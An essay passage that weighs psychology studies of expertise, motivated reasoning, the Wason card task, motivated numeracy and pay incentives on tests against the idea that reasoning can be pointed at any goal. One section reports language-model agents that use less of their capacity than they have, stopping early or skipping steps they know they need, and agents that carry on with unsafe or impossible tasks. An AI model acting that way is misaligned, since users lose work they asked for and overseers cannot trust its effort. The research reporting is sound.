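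The complexity of the men's reasoning was unrelated to their IQs. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports that the experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the non-experts 99.3, both close to the population average. So some men with low IQ scores were doing the kind of reasoning at the racetrack that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry reanalysed the data in 1988. Higher IQ was associated with being better at picking the top horse among the experts (r = 0.35), but worse among the non-experts (r = −0.25). These correlations are with success rather than complexity, so they don't directly contradict Ceci and Liker's finding, but they weaken the idea that IQ is irrelevant to betting on horses.

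Both correlations are very uncertain because the groups are so small. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so IQ could have a strong benefit or none.

Studying only regular racegoers could also have hidden a benefit of higher IQ. *Research links IQ and betting on horse racing* (2022) reports that, among more than 15,000 Finnish men, those with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses and chose more complicated bets. If men with low IQs keep going to the races only when they are unusually keen, the regulars with low IQs will be keener than the other regulars, and their extra study may make up for their lower general ability.

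Larger studies of other skills suggest that general ability matters, but less than specific knowledge and skill. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study in which 263 players of the board game Go had to choose good moves. Their scores correlated 0.18 on average with general tests of reasoning, memory and speed, and 0.46 with tests of similar abilities that used Go positions. In chess, general abilities correlate about 0.22 with playing strength. At work, cognitive ability still helps predict how well people do their jobs after long experience. There is evidently a general ability that serves many aims, though it explains only part of anyone's performance.

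### Poor readers who knew baseball

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, compared how prior knowledge and reading ability affect memory of a text. They gave a baseball quiz to all 624 pupils in two grades of an American school and chose 64 of them. Half were good readers and half were poor readers. In each group, half knew a lot about baseball and half knew little.

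The pupils silently read a 625-word account of part of a game between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. After each of its five parts, they used wooden players on a model field to act out what had happened, and then retold it in words. The table shows their average scores.

| Pupils | Correct moves (out of 40) | Ideas retold (out of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 |
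| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who didn't. Reading ability had no significant effect across all their measures combined, and they concluded that knowledge can make up for weak reading.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, call Recht and Leslie's study fatally flawed. It left out poor readers with small vocabularies, who struggle most with reading, and each of its four groups had only 16 pupils. In such a study, the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that reading ability makes no difference. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn conclude that the experiment provides no evidence on whether knowledge or reading skill matters more.

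They go too far, because the published figures do show a difference between good and poor readers. Good readers retold about 19 more ideas on average. Given Recht and Leslie's own measure of variation, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, and the gap on the task with wooden players only about 0.3% of the time. These are two of eight measures, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, but reading ability probably did help. Knowledge helped much more, by about 64 ideas. The two effects might have been closer in size if the study had included the weakest readers or used a harder text than this one, which was at about fifth-grade level.

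Another problem is that the pupils who knew baseball were probably fans. They may have read more attentively or been more curious about the result, and Recht and Leslie didn't measure interest. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson avoided this problem by supplying the relevant knowledge themselves, so that having it didn't depend on already being interested in the subject. They read out a vague passage that was hard to follow without knowing what it described. People who saw a picture of the scene first remembered more than people who saw it afterwards or not at all.

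### Using old knowledge for a new goal

A defender of the goal-slot picture can accept that the birdwatcher couldn't master shipping overnight, but still argue that knowledge is a resource that old interests built up and any new goal can use.

The reply works well within a single field. Everything the birdwatcher knows about warblers would be just as useful to her if she wanted to steal their eggs or help a company build a wind farm where few of them fly. The baseball fans also used their knowledge for a task an experimenter gave them. If people could use knowledge only for the purpose they acquired it for, the fans should have done no better than the others.

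The reply works less well between fields. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report in *A day at the stock market* that racegoers' knowledge did not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone pointed out the similarities. A general-purpose search ought to have found that knowledge without help, so this counts against the reply. But a hint was enough for the men to use what they knew, which suggests that the knowledge was not permanently tied to horse racing.

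The comparison with a library also depends on knowledge being separate from reasoning. The racing experts had partly learned a way of reasoning, including which facts to combine and when one fact should change the weight of another. The Go players' results suggest the same, because their scores on tests of reasoning about Go positions were more closely related to their play than their scores on general reasoning tests were. If people learn some of their methods of reasoning along with a subject, someone who takes up a goal in a new field loses the use of some of those methods as well as the facts they knew.

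The evidence that specific knowledge improves performance is much stronger than the evidence that interest built the knowledge, and none of it shows that the experience has to come from interest. If the birdwatcher had worked in a shipping office for ten years because she needed the salary, she might well solve the container puzzle more easily than the one about the warbler, even if she had wanted to be birdwatching the whole time.

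## Reasoning experiments in which people want a certain answer

Suppose a shipping company wants to build a dock on the birdwatcher's marsh and publishes its records to show that the existing docks are full. These records are no more interesting than the ones about the office chairs, but the birdwatcher hopes they are wrong. She may go through them line by line and discover that the company counted some ships twice. If the records had shown plenty of room at the existing docks, she might have believed them after a glance and missed a similar error.

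This is *motivated reasoning*, in which wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person reasons about it. The birdwatcher's skill and knowledge of shipping are the same whatever the records show. But whether she finds the error depends on which answer she wants, even if she sincerely believes she only wants the truth.

### Choosing what to remember and which rule to use

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of motive. People with an *accuracy goal* want the right answer, whatever it is, so they use the memories and methods they consider most appropriate. People with a *directional goal* want a particular answer, so they use the memories and methods most likely to produce it. But they also try to find a justification that would persuade an impartial observer, and if they can't find one, they accept the unwelcome answer.

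In one experiment Kunda describes, researchers led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group was quicker to remember times when they had been introverted. In a similar experiment, known extraverts rated themselves as less extraverted after hearing the case for introversion, but they still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

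Wanting a certain answer can also affect which rule people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Suppose 15% of the city's cabs are green and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 green and wrongly call 17 others green, so the chance that the cab really was green is 12 in 29, or 41%. People usually ignore how common green cabs are, which makes the witness seem too convincing. But when experimenters asked people to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they took the share of green cabs into account and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare.

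These people used a correct rule that others didn't use. Kunda notes that they may have searched harder for any good rule, rather than for one that helped their client. The results don't show whether they would also have used the rule if it had hurt the client.

Motivated reasoning doesn't always mean less thinking. In another experiment, people read a detailed account of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the conclusion, such as heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine made the disease worse, listed fewer strengths of the study and rated its methods as less sound. But they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones, so they had evidently read it closely. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate could even increase bias in people who also want a particular answer, because thinking more gives them more chances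 to justify it. At the time, nobody had properly tested this.

Kunda also suggested that a wish might only affect which question people ask. Someone who would like to be extraverted asks herself whether she is extraverted. People testing an idea tend to look for examples that fit it, so she remembers parties and forgets quiet evenings at home. If Kunda is right, people reason in the same ordinary way whatever they wish for, much as in the goal-slot picture, and the bias comes from the question they start with.

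### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a reasoning task in which people tend to look for examples that fit the rule they are testing. They see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

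The correct cards are E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't mention consonants. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. Only about 20% of people solve the task. Most choose the E, but many add the 4, which could only confirm the rule, and leave out the 7.

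Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested whether people do better on this task when they want the rule to be false. They gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, then told each student whether their "emotional lability" was high or low. The students then had to test a scientific hypothesis about a group of monks and rabbis, which was either that everyone with low emotional lability had died early or that everyone with high emotional lability had. They had to choose two of four cards, labelled "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". For the hypothesis about low lability, the correct cards were "low" and "late death".

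In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers" or "All women are empathetic" and could choose as many cards as they liked.

| Rule the students tested | Students | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People like them die early | 24 | 46% |
| People unlike them die early | 20 | 10% |
| Negative stereotype about their own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative stereotype about another group | 25 | 16% |
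| Positive stereotype about their own group | 14 | 14% |
| Positive stereotype about another group | 10 | 20% |

Nearly everyone chose the card corresponding to the E, but the groups differed in whether they also chose the one corresponding to the 7. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain the difference, because students did no better with positive stereotypes about their own group than with positive stereotypes about others. The groups were small, though, so the true difference in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 60 percentage points.

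About half of the students could evidently find the right cards when they disliked the rule, while most of those who had nothing against it failed. Earlier researchers had offered people money for the right answer or threatened to take some away. According to Dawson and colleagues, these people were highly motivated but still mostly failed. A gap that remains even when people are clearly trying counts against the goal-slot picture.

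Dawson and colleagues doubt that the successful students would have done better on a later, abstract version of the task with letters and numbers. The students were probably thinking "this can't be right", without realising that looking for a counterexample is a good way to test any rule.

The effect may also be less simple when people's wishes are political. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) used a version of the card task just before or just after the 2012 American election, with claims about who wins presidential elections. How people tested a claim depended on a combination of their ideology, the winner it predicted and whether the election had already happened.

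### Waiting for a better result

People may also go on checking for longer when they dislike an answer. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment that the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. People in the experiment believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. The experimenters told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

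Everyone therefore saw the same thing, but it was good news for some people and bad news for others. Those who thought it was bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to test themselves again. An inaccurate test would have misled both groups equally, but the people with good news would have been less likely to find out.

### Skin cream and gun control

Sometimes people want a conclusion because their friends believe it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues study *identity-protective cognition*, motivated reasoning that defends the beliefs of one's own group. They point out that one person's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but if it differs from her friends' opinion, she may lose their trust. It can therefore be in her interest to reason in ways that keep her agreeing with them, even though everyone is worse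 off if the whole country does the same.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested 1,111 American adults on their *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each person then read a table of results from an invented study. For some, the study was about whether a skin cream cured rashes, and for others it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Researchers have since given similar problems to language models. One version of the gun table had these figures:

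| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 |

At first glance, the ban seems to have failed. Crime rose in about three times as many of the cities with a ban as it fell in, and it rose in more cities with a ban than without one. But comparing 223 with 75 ignores the cities without a ban, and comparing 223 with 107 ignores the fact that the study had far more cities with a ban. As *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) explains, a correct reader has to compare two fractions:

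with a ban: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75%

without a ban: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84%

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, so this table supports the ban. In another version, Kahan and colleagues swapped the headings "rose" and "fell", so the same numbers showed that cities with a ban did worse. They also made two versions of the skin cream table by swapping the headings "rash got better" and "rash got worse".

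Overall, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. More numerate people did better on the skin cream table, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth read it correctly, compared with only 57% for the gun table. People's politics made no meaningful difference to how well they read the skin cream table, but did affect how they read the gun table. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and that the gap was 45 points for people with high numeracy.

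Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that numerate people calculate the fractions when they dislike the answer they get at first glance. A numerate supporter of gun control first thinks the table above shows that the ban failed, so she looks again, calculates the fractions and finds that it worked, while a numerate opponent likes the first answer and stops there. Less numerate people on both sides are more likely to get the table wrong however long they look. Similarly, in the card task, students found the right test more often when they disliked the rule.

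If this is right, teaching people statistics could make political disagreements worse. But the evidence that numeracy increased the gap was fairly weak from the start. The estimated increase was 20 points, give or take 16, so the true figure could have been as small as 4.

### Attempts to repeat the result

By 2017, other researchers had reported failing to reproduce the finding. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), to which Kahan belonged, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Kahan and his colleagues also argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans.

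Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand ran such a test in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel designed to represent the whole country, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers, but each person's table was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

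People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were better at reading the tables, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. Kahan and colleagues had predicted that politics would make a bigger difference among more numerate people. For gun control, the original subject, it made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among the rest, although this contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Taxation was the only subject where the result was in the predicted direction, and that result wasn't significant either.

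Most other attempts have also failed to confirm that numeracy increases bias. Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results, but the count depends on what qualifies as a success. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar problem about immigration. They report reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failure because it did not find that the most numerate people were more divided. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published their analysis plan in advance. Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) includes it among the studies that did not find the effect.

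Politics doesn't always affect how people read a table. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) showed 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though the two parties had argued bitterly about these subjects. Across a range of scientific controversies, McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that people who reason well mostly hold more pro-science beliefs, and found little sign that they use their ability to defend their politics.

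*Bias* can also mean different things. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), more numerate people made smaller errors overall when judging evidence, but numeracy did not change how far the errors leaned towards people's own opinions. The safest conclusion is that people sometimes read evidence in a way that suits their side, and that being good with numbers usually makes them more accurate without making them more partisan.

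### How honest people can check different things

People with different beliefs could behave like this even if they didn't care which answer was right. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a study of a gun ban will show that it reduced crime. She reads the table by a quick method that is right 70% of the time. If her quick reading is that the ban reduced crime, the probability that she has read the table correctly is

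(0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 95%

If her quick reading is that the ban increased crime, the probability is only

(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%

Someone reading a table has a good reason to check an answer she didn't expect and little reason to check one she did. Two people with opposite expectations should therefore check different answers and make different mistakes with the same table, even if both only want to read it correctly.

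This could explain several of the results. Students mostly expect to be healthy, so they might reasonably doubt a test that indicates otherwise. A woman who thinks of several female friends who drive well will naturally want to check a good driver when she tests the rule that all women are bad drivers. Kahan and colleagues' data also show a sign of such expectations. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime, an effect about as large as the political gap among people with low numeracy. The researchers suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work.

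Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate politics from expectations by measuring what people already believed about each policy. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. But a few survey answers can't capture everything people expect. As with interest in the example of the home full of books, a person's politics may still provide information about her expectations that the survey missed.

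Experiments that assign people's wishes at random are more convincing. Kunda describes one in which students expected to play a history quiz either with or against a man who had just answered every practice question correctly. Compared with students who expected to play with him, those who expected to play against him thought he knew less about history, that luck mattered more in the quiz, and that the average student would do better at it. The two groups had no reason to judge him differently, except that his opponents wanted him to be bad at history. But even his opponents rated him as better than average, because they couldn't ignore his perfect score.

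Kunda also points to experiments in which people freely agree to argue against their own opinion. Their opinions usually shift towards the position they argued, but not if they have taken a tranquilliser. The tranquilliser's effect is hard to explain if people only draw reasonable conclusions from what they already believe. Wishes therefore affect reasoning, although the political experiments are poor evidence of how much.

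### A hidden goal, or a skill that accuracy can't fully use

One way to fit these results to the goal-slot picture is that people's reasoning may work well but serve a goal they don't admit to, such as feeling safe or keeping their friends' trust. The birdwatcher would then be arguing for the marsh as a lawyer argues for a client. Her reasoning could be entirely retargetable, but with a different goal in place from the one she reports.

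In the larger study by Stagnaro and colleagues, numeracy helped people just as much with unwelcome tables as with welcome ones. This casts doubt on what seemed to be the best example, Kahan's numerate partisans, who apparently used their best method only when it helped their side. Simplifying the problem also seems to reduce the bias. In *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found that people's first answers to a political problem with numbers leaned towards their ideology, but leaned much less after a simpler version made the numbers clearer. If people were determined to defend their side, they wouldn't change their answers so easily, unless, as Kunda thought, they can believe only what they can justify.

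The other possibility is that people do want to be accurate, but wanting this isn't enough for them to use their full skill. The best evidence comes from the students in the card task who had nothing against their rule. They had no obvious hidden goal that a wrong answer would serve, yet most of them failed to look for a counterexample. Some may not have cared much about a task they did for course credit, but earlier participants who could win money also did badly.

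Similarly, in an experiment on the death penalty, supporters and opponents both found more fault with studies that contradicted their views. According to Kunda, telling people to be objective and unbiased made no difference. But the bias disappeared when experimenters asked people to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

One instruction was enough to get these people to judge the evidence fairly, which supports the view that reasoning can be retargeted as long as somebody supplies a specific target. The target apparently has to be more specific than "be right", for example "find a case that breaks this rule". John Wentworth similarly thought that people have a general-purpose search but are often unsure what to point it at. The birdwatcher might therefore judge the dock more fairly if, before trusting any record that favoured the marsh, she asked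 how she would have checked it had it favoured the company.

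## Incentive experiments: what people can do and what they do

Suppose the birdwatcher misses the ships that the company counted twice. She may be unable to find that kind of error, or she may not have looked hard enough. Paying her for each error she finds would help show which is true. The money could raise her deployed competence, which depends on her present motives, but not beyond her capacity.

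### Measuring unused capacity

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure of how fully an agent uses its capacity for a goal that somebody gives it. (One of them was Rohin Shah, who had argued with John Wentworth about retargeting a human brain.) They call it *goal-directedness*:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (best return at that capability level − random return)

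The return is the agent's average score, and the random return is what it would score by choosing actions at random. The measure is 1 for an agent that makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

Suppose random guessing earns 20 points on the shipping puzzle, the birdwatcher scores 65, and the best she could do is 80. Her goal-directedness is (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.75. On the warbler puzzle, she might score 86 when the best she could do is 90, which gives 66 ÷ 70 = 0.94. Of the 21 extra points she scores on the warbler puzzle, 10 come from her higher capacity for it and 11 from using more of that capacity.

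The 80 and the 90 are hard to find out because nobody can observe capacity directly. Everitt and colleagues estimated it for language models by testing them separately on the parts of a larger task. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

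In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added the model's errors from the separate test to the true heights of the blocks, then picked the two blocks that looked tallest. By repeating this 10,000 times, they worked out how tall the model's towers would be on average if it measured as carefully while building as it did when it only had to measure.

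With one reading of each, a 7.5-centimetre block will look taller than an 8-centimetre block about 32% of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each reduces this to about 3%.

### Language models that measured too little

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

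Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better on the tower task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially when there were five blocks. Even with encouragement, it remained far below its estimated capacity.

A score below 1 could have other causes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents often do well on the parts of a task but fail the whole, perhaps because they are bad at combining the parts. But Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always knew they should measure the blocks first. The length of the text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the drop either. The models may also have been pursuing other goals, such as keeping their answers short, which developers often train them to do. The score could also overstate a model's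 goal-directedness, because a model that was careless even in the separate tests would have had more capacity than estimated.

These models are now old. Later tests, which have mostly used other measures, suggest that newer models also stop early, though on much longer tasks. In *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks, one leading model scored zero on seven tasks. On four of them, it wrote a detailed plan that named the right pages and then stopped after a few steps. *SkillHorizon* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages but submitted its answer after 11, having used 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts.

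The same model succeeded on 18% of 50 finance tasks in the researchers' usual setup, but on 84% in OpenAI's Codex software. Most of its failures in the usual setup therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit of the model. But the software can affect what a model is able to do as well as how long it keeps going, so we can't treat the whole difference as unused capacity.

Models that sometimes stop early can also pursue a goal too stubbornly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-using agents unsafe, contradictory or impossible tasks and found that, on average, they tried to carry on in 81% of cases. In a maze experiment from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

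### Pay and IQ scores

Researchers can't easily divide most human tasks into separate parts the way Everitt and colleagues did, so they usually look for unused capacity by raising the pay, which should make people try harder. If people try harder and a gap between two scores remains, the gap must be due to ability, knowledge or strategy rather than effort. The experimenter therefore has to check that the higher pay increased effort.

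For years, the best-known evidence came from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), which combined experiments with a total of 2,008 people. In each experiment, researchers chose at random who would get a reward for doing well on an intelligence test. Rewards seemed to raise scores by about 9.6 IQ points. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), the gain was only about 4 points for people who started above average but almost 15 for those who started below it. These results suggested that low scores often reflected low effort.

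Almost a quarter of the data in Duckworth and colleagues' paper came from a 1978 paper by the psychologist Stephen Breuning and a co-author, who reported that prizes such as record albums and portable radios raised pupils' scores. In 1987, a US government inquiry found that Breuning had fabricated results in other research. The journal eventually retracted the 1978 paper because of concerns about its data. Duckworth and colleagues then reanalysed the remaining experiments and retracted their paper in May 2025 (Retraction Watch, *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report*, 2025).

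| Estimated effect of rewards | Standard deviations | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2011 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| Without the 1978 paper | 0.47 | 7.1 |
| Also corrected for publication bias | 0.16 | 2.4 |

The effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish large effects more readily than small ones. Warne (2025) reports the figures in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*. He had pressed for the retraction of the 1978 paper and works on a commercial IQ test, but he takes the figures from the retraction notice.

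Newer experiments had similar results. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac published three experiments with more than 1,200 adults in all, in which money raised scores by about 2.5 IQ points. Offering more money did not raise scores further. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, 99 adults reported trying harder when they were paid, but their scores did not detectably improve.

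People's reports of their effort can mislead, though, because someone who finds a test easy may conclude afterwards that she tried hard. In *Is trying harder enough?*, 393 adults answered questions about their effort before and after a short reasoning test. Their scores correlated with the effort they reported afterwards (r = 0.24), but hardly at all with the effort they had said they would make (r = 0.03).

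The same article describes two larger experiments in which people had to imagine folding and unfolding paper. After a first test, half of them could earn £2 by getting at least one more question right on a second. The bonus increased the effort people said they would make, but it did not detectably raise their scores. The article concludes that effort doesn't raise cognitive performance at all. That goes too far, because someone who makes no effort and answers at random will do badly. In the first of these experiments, with 500 people, the bonus also raised intended effort by only 0.18 standard deviations. In the other, with 1,237 people, the results were compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of 0.62 standard deviations in score for each standard deviation of effort. Even a gain that large would be hard to detect if effort had barely changed.

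More likely, these adults were already trying, since they had volunteered and each paper-folding test lasted only three minutes. This is good but limited evidence for the goal-slot picture, because agreeing to take the test seems to have been enough for them to use nearly all of their capacity.

### Twenty-five dollars for a maths test

Pupils who take a test because their school tells them to may not be trying as hard as they can. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) compared pupils in two American and four Shanghai high schools, using old questions from PISA. Governments use this international test to compare countries, but it doesn't affect pupils' marks.

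The 2017 working paper gives results for 447 American pupils and for 280 pupils in three of the Shanghai schools. Everyone had 25 minutes for 25 maths questions. Just before the test, the experimenters gave some of the Americans $25 in an envelope and told them they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Some of the Shanghai pupils received a similar amount in local prices. The pupils didn't know about the money in advance, so it couldn't have made them study more.

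The money raised the American pupils' scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. Without pay, they left many of the later questions blank, and the money increased the share of second-half questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points. They also got a larger share of the attempted questions right, so they weren't just guessing. Shanghai pupils, who answered nearly every question without pay, gained only about a quarter of a question, which could easily be due to chance.

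Gneezy and colleagues estimate that a similar improvement across the United States would have moved the country from 36th to about 19th in the 2012 PISA maths rankings. But The Hechinger Report notes that the Shanghai pupils still got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans. So effort explains part of the gap between the two samples, but most of it must have another cause, unless $25 was far too little to make the Americans try their hardest. Neither sample represents its whole country.

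Like stronger pupils, the weakest American pupils attempted more questions because of the money, but their scores hardly changed. They were willing to try harder but apparently didn't know enough maths for it to help. If the birdwatcher had never learned to read shipping records, paying her might lead her to read more of them without finding more errors.

### A month's income for a right answer

One objection to all these experiments is that the sums are small. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford a large reward. Some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the typical student's monthly income.

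The students answered questions that people often get wrong. Some had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, how much is the ball? (It costs 5 shillings, not 10.) Other questions required students to consider how rare a disease was when judging a positive test, much like the green cab problem. The students also did two versions of the four-card task, one about numbers and colours and one in which they had to enforce the rule that anyone drinking alcohol in a bar must be at least 18.

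| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Correct with bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, given as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, given as numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Four cards, numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Four cards, drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Students spent about 40% longer on each question when the bonus was larger, so they were evidently trying harder. But only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. For the cards with numbers and colours, the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. The larger bonus also did not reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers on students' estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Researchers whom Enke and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

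The students may not have realised that they needed to think differently. Their average confidence in their answers to the card tasks was 6.2 out of 7, and it was about the same whichever bonus they could earn. A student who is sure she has chosen the right cards will probably check them again in the same way, however much money is at stake. Enke and colleagues similarly suggest that solving these problems depends more on looking at them in the right way than on effort.

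Changing the story on the cards had a much larger effect than changing the pay. The two card tasks have the same logic, but the share of correct answers was 40 percentage points higher in the version about drinking, even with the standard bonus. If many students already had the general reasoning ability the task requires, a month's income was not enough to make them use it on numbers and colours. But some psychologists think people are especially good at noticing rule-breakers. If so, success on the drinking version might show a narrower ability, and it is hard to say exactly how much of their capacity the students left unused.

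### When higher stakes make people worse

Very large rewards may even reduce performance. In 2009, Dan Ariely and three colleagues published experiments on *choking under pressure*, which means doing worse because so much depends on the result. Their tasks included fitting pieces into frames, throwing darts and memorising sequences. In rural India, people who could win the largest bonuses did worse than people who could win smaller ones. A large prize may make people anxious or make them think about movements they usually perform automatically.

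There is some reason for caution about this evidence. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a journal retracted a different paper by Ariely, about deadlines, after a failed replication and signs of data tampering. That retraction doesn't concern the 2009 experiments, but the same result from independent researchers with large samples would be better evidence. Enke and colleagues found no clear sign of choking in their reasoning tasks, even with a month's income at stake.

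If choking does occur, people's scores at the highest pay may not be the best they can do. Suppose the birdwatcher finds 6 errors for no pay, 9 for £20 and 7 for £5,000. An experimenter who compared only the two extremes would conclude that she used most of her capacity without pay, even though she could find at least 9 errors. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several levels of pay and comparing her best score with her unpaid one.

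### What "retargetable" could mean

People who call human reasoning retargetable might mean only that a person can pursue almost any goal to some extent. The experiments support this for short tasks. Shanghai pupils worked through 25 maths questions for no reward, and British adults imagined folding paper for a little over a pound. This is close to the ability Wentworth described, but nobody in these experiments had to pursue a new goal for years.

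A stronger claim is that some incentive would bring out a person's full capacity for any goal. The evidence is mixed. Twenty-five dollars brought out some unused capacity in American pupils, while volunteers for IQ tests seem to have had little unused capacity. But a hundredfold increase in pay did not help the Nairobi students with the abstract card task, although the right hint or a different story might have. The claim is also very hard to refute, because whenever one reward fails, a defender can suggest another. A claim about a particular incentive is easier to test, and the Nairobi result shows that money doesn't always work.

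The goal-slot picture depends on an even stronger claim, that merely adopting a goal is enough to bring a person's full capacity to it. Results from short IQ tests fit this claim fairly well. The American pupils' results seem to contradict it, but the pupils may never have adopted the goal of doing well on a test that didn't count. The Nairobi students are harder to explain, since they had good reason to want the right answer and spent longer looking for it. A defender could still say that most of them lacked the capacity to solve the abstract problem, but then a person's capacity to apply the same logic would depend heavily on whether the problem is about drinkers or coloured cards.

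### Whether pay replaces a goal

Paying the birdwatcher to check shipping records doesn't make her care about shipping. She may be looking for errors to earn money for new binoculars. One could therefore object that experiments with pay only attach a new task to an old goal, as Benito's job did, instead of giving people a new goal, so what Wentworth called the outermost call stays the same.

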